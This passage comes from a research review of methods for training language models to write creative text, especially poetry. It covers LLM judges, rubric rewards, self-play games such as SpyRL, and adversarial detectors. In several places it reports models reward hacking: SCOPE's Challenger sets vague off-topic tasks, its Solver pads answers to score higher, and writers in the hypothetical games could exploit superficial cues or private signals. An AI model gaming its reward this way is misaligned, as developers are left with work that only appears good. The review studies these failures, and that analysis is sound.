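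The evidence for this is thin. The other two models that reason first scored 62.5% and 56.8%, and on LitBench, training a judge to reason first lowered its accuracy to 72%. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger model from the same family as the 81.8% winner, which scored 65.1% on LitBench. A high score on one set of preferences evidently doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

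WritingPreferenceBench includes only a few poems. Nearly all the accuracies for English poetry are multiples of 4%, which implies about 25 pairs. The 14 judges averaged 65% on these, or about 16 pairs, and guessing at random would do at least that well one time in nine. On about 23 pairs of scripts, they averaged 32%, and 13 of the 14 did worse than chance. Random guessing would do that badly about one time in twenty, so the low average may be bad luck, with a few pairs misleading all the judges. If it isn't, using these judges to train a model to write scripts would move it away from what the annotators liked.

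*SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) presents a method of training by reward and uses a judge model to score generated poems on seven qualities, each from 1 to 10. One person also rated 30 of the poems without knowing which method had produced them, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the judge's. For meeting summaries the correlation was 0.89, probably because it is easier to agree on whether a summary includes the important facts. The result for poems is encouraging, but it reflects one person's taste, and with only 30 poems the true correlation could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.87.

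Using several judge models may not help as much as using several people, because averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share, and models trained on similar text may well share many. *HoWToBench* (2026), a test of how well models write, reports correlations above 0.5 between the scores of different judge models. But two of those models, GLM and GPT, agreed very poorly with human experts, whose own ratings correlated with one another at 0.67.

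### What the judges overrate

Judge models seem to share a preference for writing by AI. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and a judge model rate 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models, without telling the raters who wrote them. People gave the human stories an average of 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be chance. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story 5. It also gave every AI story full marks for originality and fluency.

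A reward like this gives the model little to learn from. When every attempt scores 5, the model learns nothing because no attempt counts as better than another. Before that, the reward would mainly train the model to sound more like AI.

The judge was also bad at ranking the human stories. Its ratings for surprise had a rank correlation of only 0.01 with people's. The correlation was highest for elaboration (the amount of detail), at 0.31. Elaboration was also the quality most closely related to the judge's own ratings for creativity. Some of the disagreement may arise because the judge gave nearly everything top marks, which hides differences it might have detected. Asking it to choose between two stories would prevent this, but when Claude had to choose in Fein and colleagues' experiment with new stories, it did no better than chance.

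Judge models can also miss faults that a program could catch. Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025), in *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, had six language models write 15,000 poems in the style of the Tang dynasty, whose regulated verse has strict patterns of tone and rhyme. The models then rated the poems, and three tended to rate their own work higher than the others did. Experts who read 150 of the poems marked them down for metrical errors that the models had largely overlooked.

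The models in this experiment were small and are now old, and only one expert rated each poem. Still, a program can easily check tone patterns and rhymes, so a developer who wants regular verse can use the judge only for the rest. This would make the metre correct, but poem A shows that correct metre might do little to improve the poetry.

Judges are also known to favor longer texts. Fein and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs without correcting for length, and it strongly preferred the longer story. Yu and colleagues also tested whether formatting and a confident tone could mislead judges, with 50 pairs for each. On the pairs with misleading formatting, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better text only 28% of the time without a rubric and 74% with one. On misleading tone, a rubric improved GPT-OSS-120B from 48% to 94%. All nine models did better with rubrics on all three kinds of pair, which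 is good evidence that rubrics help judges ignore superficial features. But the pairs were fixed in advance, whereas a model in training may learn to write texts that fool the judge even when it has a rubric.

Yu and colleagues propose going further, by separating the causes of real quality from "spurious" features such as length or style, which special classifiers would detect. This might work well for medical advice, but style is much of what readers care about in poetry, and penalizing it could easily make the poems worse.

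### Teaching a judge to give better reasons

A judge that compares two texts has only two possible answers, so it can be right by luck. If training rewards only the verdict, it will also strengthen the bad reasoning behind lucky guesses. To try to fix this, Li and colleagues used 60,000 pairs of texts with a known preference, 12,000 of which came with a written human critique. They trained a second model on these critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should make. A third model then checked the judge's critique against the list.

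If the judge gets m points right, leaves out u and gets e wrong, the quality of its critique is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that gets three points right, leaves one out and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or about 0.67. Wrong claims lower the score more than omissions do, so padding a critique with doubtful remarks doesn't help. The judge's reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 plus a multiple of q for a right one.

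The largest gain in judging creative work was modest, from 59.6% to 65.2% on a test of writing quality for a judge based on the model Gemma3-12B. On LitBench, the same judge improved from 67.0% to 69.6%, but simpler training on the same preferences, without the critiques, reached 69.3%. The judge's reasons improved more clearly. Among correct verdicts, 17% had unreliable reasons, compared with 26% when the researchers removed the reward for good critiques. But GPT-5.5 decided which reasons were unreliable, so even this result depends on a machine judge.

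The human comments were mostly about ordinary chatbot answers. Poets' comments on poems might teach a judge model more about poetry, but hiring enough poets would be expensive, and they might disagree about which points a good critique should make.

### Training writers on these scores

Yu and colleagues cite *Writing-Zero* (2025), by Jia and colleagues, for its attempt to connect writing with the kind of reward used in mathematics and for its warning that models learn to raise such rewards by being wordy. Another influential method, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) by Gunjal and colleagues, gets its rubrics from a powerful language model. Two systems from 2026 try to do without powerful models or human examples by having a model write its own tasks and rubrics.

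In Huang and colleagues' system, POP, one small model sets, answers and marks its own tasks. For creative writing, it reads a description of a book and writes a task and an example answer based on it. It then writes up to 32 new answers without seeing the description. With the description and example in view again, it writes a rubric of at most five criteria and marks every answer. Training makes the model more likely to write the answer with the highest mark and less likely to write the one with the lowest. The researchers discard pairs whose lengths differ by more than 100 words, so that the model doesn't simply learn to write longer answers.

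The description is meant to make judging easier than writing by giving the judge information that the writer lacked. This makes good sense for medical questions, which POP also trains on, because the source text may contain the right answer. A book description helps the judge much less. The judge may learn from it that a novel is about two sisters on a farm, but not whether a paragraph about them is any good. The version of the model that already followed instructions gave its own creative answers an average score of 1.66 out of 2, and the ones it preferred 1.95, so it had little room left to give better writing a higher score.

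On a creative writing test scored by another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, POP raised the instruction-following model's score from 59.8 to 62.6 and the untuned version's from 42.3 to 44.3. Both gains are less than two standard errors, so either could be luck, though seeing a gain in both models makes that somewhat less likely. Training the instruction-following model directly on the book descriptions lowered its score to 53.9, so the benefit of POP probably didn't come just from the extra text about books.

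SCOPE, by Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, is closer to a game between two players. A Challenger reads Wikipedia and sets tasks, such as planning something or writing a text, and a Solver searches for information and answers them. An unchanging copy of the original model writes a rubric from the source document and answers yes or no to each item. If g is the Solver's average score on a task, the part of the Challenger's reward that depends on difficulty is

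$$f(g) = 1 - 2\left|g - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver gets half the marks, and zero when it gets all or none. This keeps the tasks hard enough to be useful as the Solver improves. In writing, though, a score of one half can also mean that the rubric is bad, and the Challenger gets the same reward either way.

Both players exploited flaws in their rewards, and Kwan and colleagues report that a separate fix prevented each kind of reward hacking. The Challenger set vague tasks unrelated to the source document, so the researchers stopped rewarding tasks that failed a relevance check. The Solver wrote longer and longer answers because the judge scored them higher, so the researchers multiplied its rubric score by a number that stays at 1 up to a certain length and then falls smoothly almost to zero.

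The table gives scores for creative writing before and after training. The middle column is for models trained on about 9,000 tasks that others had prepared, including about 4,000 with rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*.

| Model | Before | Trained on prepared tasks | Trained with SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.5 | 11.9 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.9 | 21.0 | 28.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.8 | 12.8 | 18.7 |

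SCOPE improved all three models at creative writing, while the prepared tasks made two of them worse. More than half of the prepared tasks came from collections about searching and scientific literature, so this doesn't show that ready-made rubrics are bad for writing. Practice with Wikipedia surprisingly improved the models' fiction, perhaps because they became better at following instructions, which would help with almost any task.

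A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, again judged the results. It wasn't the judge used in training, so the models must have learned something that more than one judge rates highly. That something could be better writing, or just what judge models tend to rate highly, and only human readers could tell us which.

### Why the writing becomes more alike

A model that wants only the highest reward should find the kind of text that the judge likes best and write nothing else, even if the judge likes another kind almost as much. Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training gives each text y the probability

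$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where p₀ is its probability before training and r its reward. Suppose a model writes sad and funny poems equally often, and the judge gives 0.80 to the sad ones and 0.79 to the funny ones. If β is 0.01, the model ends up writing sad poems 73% of the time. If β is 0.001, it writes about 22,000 sad poems for every funny one. A larger β would preserve variety, but it would also stop the model from learning as much, so developers have to decide how much of each they want.

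Models may have little variety to lose. Ma and colleagues compared the meaning of the Tang poems from different models and found average similarities above 0.94, where 1 is identical. The models favoured different words, but hardly changed the content when asked to imitate different poets. Some of this similarity comes from the tradition, which is full of moons, geese and green mountains.

Tasks can also become alike when a model writes its own. Yu and colleagues had models invent 1,000 requests each and measured how many distinct kinds they produced. DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of 12, and GPT-5.5 about 11. Giving a model a collection of human-written requests as examples raised the number to 29. POP and SCOPE use book descriptions and Wikipedia articles to make tasks more varied. Drawing on human-written text is an easy and fairly convincing remedy for repetitive tasks, but a model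 can still answer a thousand different requests in the same style.

Yu and colleagues also suggest rewarding novelty directly, by penalizing text that the model was very likely to write. But Tutone and colleagues found that people tended to rate a story lower the more unpredictable it was to a language model, although the relation was weak. Stories whose sentences differed more in meaning also tended to get lower ratings for creativity. Rewarding unlikely text would produce more varied stories, but readers might well like them less.

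## Games in which players detect a hidden fact from the writing

When a judge model prefers the worse of two poems, nobody can prove the mistake from the record, because the record doesn't contain the right answer. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes using games in which a program records the right answer in advance. The program sets a fact and hides it, and the players write, then try to work out the fact from one another's writing. The program can check each guess against its record without scoring the writing.

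### Hiding a fact and asking for it back

RLVR is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the extra S stands for "self". The idea comes from one way language models learn from ordinary text. A program hides a word in a sentence from a book and has the model predict it. The hidden word is the answer, so nobody has to write one.

Wang and colleagues do the same for rewards. The program secretly changes something about a task, such as a story prompt, and records the change. The model does the task, then uses the finished work to answer a question about the change, and the program compares the answer with its record. This can improve the work only if the answer depends on how good the work is, so the choice of hidden fact is the most important part of the method.

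SpyRL, for example, is based on the party game Who Is the Spy? Five players each write a story of 300 to 500 words. Four of them, the civilians, see a complete writing prompt. The fifth, the spy, sees the same prompt with a continuous 20% of it missing. The players then read all five stories and vote on who the spy was. A correct vote scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. A random guess would be right one time in five.

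Suppose the prompt is "A lighthouse keeper finds a letter addressed to her and dated a hundred years ago," and the spy's copy omits the date. The spy might write a good story about a letter from a dead husband, but it would stand out because the other four stories are all about a letter older than the woman it is addressed to.

It isn't entirely clear how much of the prompt the spy sees. The main text of the paper and Hugging Face's *SpyRL Qwen3 4B Writing*, the download page for one of the trained models, both say that 20% of the prompt is missing. But the instructions in the paper's appendix tell the players that the spy received no prompt at all, which would make the spy much easier to catch.

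### The writers' reward

The votes also determine what the players earn for their stories. Let m with a subscript u be the number of votes against the spy, m with a subscript j the number against civilian j, and m̄ the average number against the civilians, of whom there are n. The rewards are

$$r_u = -\beta\,(m_u - \bar m), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{n}(m_u - \bar m) - \lambda\,(m_j - \bar m)$$

The weight β controls the contest between the spy and the civilians, and λ controls the comparison among the civilians.

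If both weights are 1, and the spy gets three votes and one civilian gets two, the civilians average half a vote and the spy scores −2.5. Each of the four civilians receives a quarter of the spy's loss, or 0.625. The civilian with two votes then loses 1.5 for being that far above the civilians' average, and ends with −0.875. The other three each gain 0.5 for being half a vote below it, and end with 1.125. The five scores sum to zero.

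The spy has a harder job, so the training process subtracts the average score for each player's role from that player's score, as *SPIRAL* did. A spy whom most players caught can still earn credit if spies usually do worse. In mathematics, where the players write and solve problems, Wang and colleagues found that training without this step lowered the model's average on seven tests from 41.4 to 37.5, while training with it raised the average to 50.4.

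They also alternate between training the voting and training the writing. According to the appendix, the detectors train until they are right 90% of the time, and then the writers train until the detectors are wrong 40% of the time, as when three votes go to the spy and two to a civilian. Training both at once made the model worse at mathematics than before training, probably because untrained detectors were rewarding the writers almost at random.

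### What the trained model's stories were like

The researchers compared stories by the trained Qwen3-4B with stories by the untrained model and by two versions trained with other self-play methods, R-Zero and Absolute Zero. GPT-4o judged each pair of stories in both orders. Ten doctoral students also ranked stories by all four models for 400 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each story. The table shows how often each judge preferred the SpyRL story overall, on two collections of prompts.

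| SpyRL against | GPT-4o, WritingPrompts | GPT-4o, WritingBench | Students, WritingPrompts | Students, WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 81.3% | 75.1% | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| R-Zero | 78.9% | 75.0% | 78.5% | 80.5% |
| Absolute Zero | 75.6% | 71.1% | 74.0% | 72.0% |

These differences are too large to be luck, since the standard error of the students' figures is about three points with 200 prompts in each collection. The students' verdicts are also the kind of evidence that POP and SCOPE lacked. But each student ranked the stories for 40 prompts and only one student read each set, so the experiment doesn't show how far the students agreed, and doctoral students aren't necessarily experienced readers of fiction.

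Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o agreed well with the students. When GPT-4o preferred the SpyRL story, the student did too in 91.0% of cases. But the students preferred the SpyRL story about 80% of the time overall, so a judge that always chose it would have agreed with them about 80% of the time. If the figure was exactly 80%, then when a student preferred the other story, GPT-4o agreed only about 63% of the time.

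The comparison with rubrics is closer. The researchers trained another copy of the same small model by having GPT-4o, a much stronger model, mark its stories against a rubric, which cost about $900. SpyRL, which trained the model on its own votes, won nearly half of the comparisons with this copy (48.9% on WritingPrompts and 48.2% on WritingBench). It did slightly better on novelty and emotion and worse on coherence and consistency. GPT-4o also decided these comparisons, which probably favoured the copy trained on its marks.

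Players in SpyRL evidently learn from the task they perform between votes, so the game alone doesn't teach them to write. A model that had played with summaries won 59.1% of creative writing comparisons with the untrained model, mostly because its stories were more coherent and consistent. A model that had played with mathematics problems won only 40.9%, so the training had made its stories worse.

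### Do suspicious stories make bad stories?

Wang and colleagues tested whether the votes measure quality by running 100 games with story prompts and having GPT-4o rank the five stories in each game from 1 (best) to 5. Stories with no votes had an average rank of 2.53, and those with eight votes averaged 4.80. They did the same for 100 games with summaries of government reports.

| Votes received | Average rank of stories | Average rank of summaries |
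|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.53 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 3.14 | 3.38 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.22 |
| 4 | 3.83 | 4.30 |
| 5 | 3.70 | 4.40 |
| 6 | 3.88 | 4.75 |
| 7 | 4.38 | 4.50 |
| 8 | 4.80 | 5.00 |

Five players with one vote each can't give anyone eight votes, and the paper doesn't explain the number. The model produces eight responses to every prompt during training, so the eight votes could be one detector's eight responses to the same five stories. That would be like asking one reader eight times, and agreement among the votes would be little evidence that other readers would agree.

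The average rank GPT-4o gave the stories hardly changed between two votes and six, although the reward formula gives a story with six votes a much lower score than a story with two. There were only 500 stories, and most probably got few votes, so the middle averages may be too noisy to show a real difference. For summaries, the average rank worsened more steadily, perhaps because a gap makes a summary worse.

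A bigger problem is that the averages combine spies with civilians. If the detectors usually catch the spy, and GPT-4o ranks the spy's story last because that story ignores part of the prompt, stories with many votes would have bad ranks even if votes for civilians' stories were unrelated to quality. Separate averages for the civilians would show whether those votes are related to quality, since all four civilians write from the same prompt.

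### Who decides a writer's score

The detectors' reward is as objective as the result of a chess game. The program chose the spy, so each vote is right or wrong regardless of anyone's taste. A higher score also means a better detector, which is the aim of this part of the game.

A program also calculates the writers' reward exactly, but from votes, which are a model's opinions. In their outline of the algorithm, Wang and colleagues describe the writers' rewards as "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors". In the worked example, the program's record proves that both votes against the civilian were wrong, yet they lowered that player's reward by two points compared with the other civilians. A correct vote always goes to the spy, so it can't distinguish one civilian from another. Anything a player learns from the game about writing better than another player with the same prompt must therefore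 come from mistaken votes.

The detectors' instructions influence which mistakes they make. The instructions include the full prompt, and detectors are told to check whether a story matches it, but also to suspect stories that are shallow, badly constructed or unimaginative. These criteria are effectively a rubric for quality. According to the model's Hugging Face page, the training used no judge model, which is true only in the sense that the judge was part of the system. The instructions also make the link between votes and quality less surprising, because a detector that follows them will vote against bad stories whether or not bad writing indicates missing information.

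The hidden fact lets training correct the detectors' mistakes, which an ordinary judge has no equivalent for. If the detectors never suspect a story that quotes Shakespeare, spies will learn to quote him and the detectors will miss them. The detectors earn no reward for those votes, so training will teach them to stop trusting the quotations. A fixed judge with the same weakness would keep rewarding the quotations.

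Unfortunately, the same correction can remove good taste. If spies write as beautifully as civilians, a story's beauty is no evidence of who wrote it, and a detector that considers it will make more mistakes. As detectors improve, their votes should depend more on the one thing that distinguishes the spy, which is not having read the whole prompt. In the lighthouse game, a civilian's safest opening is "The letter was a hundred years old," because it shows knowledge of the whole prompt, and the rest of the story can then be dull without making the player look like the spy.

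Readers nevertheless preferred the trained model's stories, especially for novelty and emotion. One explanation is that the missing words make the spy's story weaker, so writers with more information write better stories. Another is that the writers are told to include subtext, a turning point and fresh imagery, and the model may have learned to include these without being told. Giving the untrained model the same instructions as a control would show how much they contribute.

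The most informative experiment would remove the spy, give every player the full prompt and let them vote as before. Wang and colleagues did this only in mathematics. The model's score on one test rose from 68.2% to 71.6% without a spy and to 79.5% with one, so the hidden fact accounted for most of the gain. The result might differ for stories, because mathematics problems have right answers and can easily become unsolvable when information is missing.

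A reward can be invalid even if it needs no outside judge. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) first tried rewarding a model for its confidence in its own writing, which requires no judge. The model collapsed into highly predictable text with less meaningful content. SpyRL avoids that failure because predictable text doesn't protect a spy who has missed the point from being detected.

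### Hidden facts for a poem

A designer who wanted better poems could use the same method with a different hidden fact. A program would have to be able to record this fact, and good writing would have to be the easiest way to win. Several candidates meet the first condition.

A program could take a published poem, replace one line with one written by the model, and ask a detector which line is the substitute. The model would earn a reward when the detector chose wrongly. William Blake's "The Tyger" begins "Tyger Tyger, burning bright, / In the forests of the night". A substitute for the second line might be "In the middle of the night", which has the same metre and rhyme but is flat, while Blake's forests make the night a place where a tiger could live. A detector could use this difference in poetic quality to identify the substitute.

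A detector could find the substituted line in "The Tyger" without judging the writing, because any language model has seen the poem many times and could remember the original line. The designer could use unpublished poems, though a detector might still catch the substitute by its modern vocabulary. The writer could also win without writing well, because a substitute only has to be inconspicuous. Most poems contain a few plain connecting lines, and a model that learned to imitate those would often escape detection. If the original line was weak, a much better substitute might even be easier to spot.

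A detector could also read two drafts of a stanza and guess which the poet wrote later, with the manuscripts supplying the answer. This comes closer to measuring quality, since poets usually revise to make a poem better. However, many readers prefer William Wordsworth's 1805 version of *The Prelude* to the one published in 1850, after decades of revision. If the model wrote both versions itself, it could also mark the later one with a private signal, such as a question mark at the end.

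The program could instead give the writer a secret subject, such as a father's death, and ask a reader to pick it from a list that also includes a brother's death and a divorce. This would reward poems that convey something definite, but the quickest way to win is to write "my father died". Forbidding those words would turn the game into a version of Taboo, in which a good clue about an empty armchair might do as well as a good poem. A longer list of more similar subjects would require more precision, but it would also favour poems that work like riddles. The game would also penalize the many good poems that are deliberately ambiguous.

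In all these games, the two conditions differ in more than beauty, and both the detector and the writer can use whichever difference is easiest. The designer can remove the easy differences one at a time by matching length, vocabulary and metre. But if the pairs match in everything except beauty, the detector has to recognize beauty to win, and somebody must already have recognized it to choose the pairs.

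### Learning to pass as a human poet

In the last candidate game, a detector reads a master's poem and an imitation and guesses which is which. Researchers have tried versions of this, called adversarial training, for about a decade. The detector learns to separate human texts from the model's, the model earns a reward for fooling it, and both keep learning. The hidden fact is who wrote the text, which has a definite answer, and human poems tend to be better than a weak model's.

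The mathematics shows what this kind of training aims at. If a detector sees equal numbers of human and machine texts, and a text of kind y makes up a share h of the human ones and a share g of the machine ones, then the best possible estimate of the probability that a person wrote it is

$$D(y) = \frac{h(y)}{h(y)+g(y)}$$

Suppose 10% of human poems and 40% of the model's mention moonlight. The detector should then give a moonlit poem a 20% chance of being human, and the model will earn more by writing about something else. This discourages the sameness that comes from using a fixed judge. The model does best when each kind of poem is as common in its work as in human work, so that every kind has a 50% chance of being human. It gets no credit for going beyond what people write, because the perfect detector would identify a kind of poem that no person has written as a machine's work, however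 good it was.

Early experiments had modest success. *SeqGAN* (2016) trained a program to write Chinese poems against such a detector. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry then judged 20 real poems, 20 by the program and 20 by a program with ordinary training. The researchers concluded that their program's poems seemed about as human as the real ones. But in *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation* (2017), people who graded poems from 1 to 10 gave the highest grades to the human ones. A poem can pass as human without being as good as a human poem. *Learning Rhyming Constraints using Structured Adversaries* (2019) used a specially designed detector to teach a program to rhyme. Rhyme suits the method well because it is a definite difference between verse and other text.

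The best recent test on poetry is in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), which tried a method called RARO on Qwen2.5 models. In RARO, one model acts as both writer and critic. The critic reads an expert's poem and the writer's poem on the same subject, then picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The writer is rewarded when the critic picks wrongly and gets a smaller reward for a tie.

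Letting the critic declare a tie keeps it from rewarding the writer at random once the writer becomes good. A critic that has to choose between two equally convincing poems can only guess. If a tie earns the critic, say, 0.6 of a point, the critic does better to declare one whenever it is less than 60% sure of its choice, and the writer then gets a steady reward for a poem that the critic can't tell from an expert's. The critic also practises on pairs from earlier in training, so that it doesn't forget how to catch the writer's old tricks.

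RARO's poems beat the expert poems more often than poems from the other training methods did, by 19.1 percentage points. But GPT-5, a separate and stronger model, picked the winners, and judge models have a poor record with poetry, so it is still unclear whether readers of poetry would prefer RARO's poems too.

Other researchers have worked on keeping the detector useful. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a reward model that stops learning invites reward hacking, and updates its detector throughout training, although that detector separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker one's. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a human-text detector with a fixed check, and only answers that pass the check can receive a reward from the detector. For a sonnet, a program could check the metre and rhyme first, so that the detector would have to use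 some other difference. The same paper warns that the writer may cycle between styles as the detector forgets those it had learned to catch, much as self-play can cycle when readers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li and colleagues found that ordinary judge models, and even rubrics written by a model, underrated expert human writing relative to fluent machine prose. They therefore adjusted the instructions for writing rubrics until the rubrics scored expert texts, including prize-winning fiction, above the texts of current models. Once a model trains on such a rubric, the gap between its scores and the experts' can close. This may mean that the model now writes like the experts, or that it has learned to produce what the rubric rewards. Using prize-winning fiction also relies on human judges, since a prize panel decided which stories count as expert.

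A model rewarded for passing as Emily Dickinson can copy her dashes and capital letters long before it can write anything as strange as her poems, and a weak detector will accept the result. With a better detector, the model might eventually produce convincing new Dickinson poems, but it would get no reward for writing in any other style. When Dickinson's poems first appeared in 1890, her editors changed the punctuation and some of the rhymes to make them more like the verse that readers knew. A detector trained on the published poetry of her time would also have favored more conventional verse.
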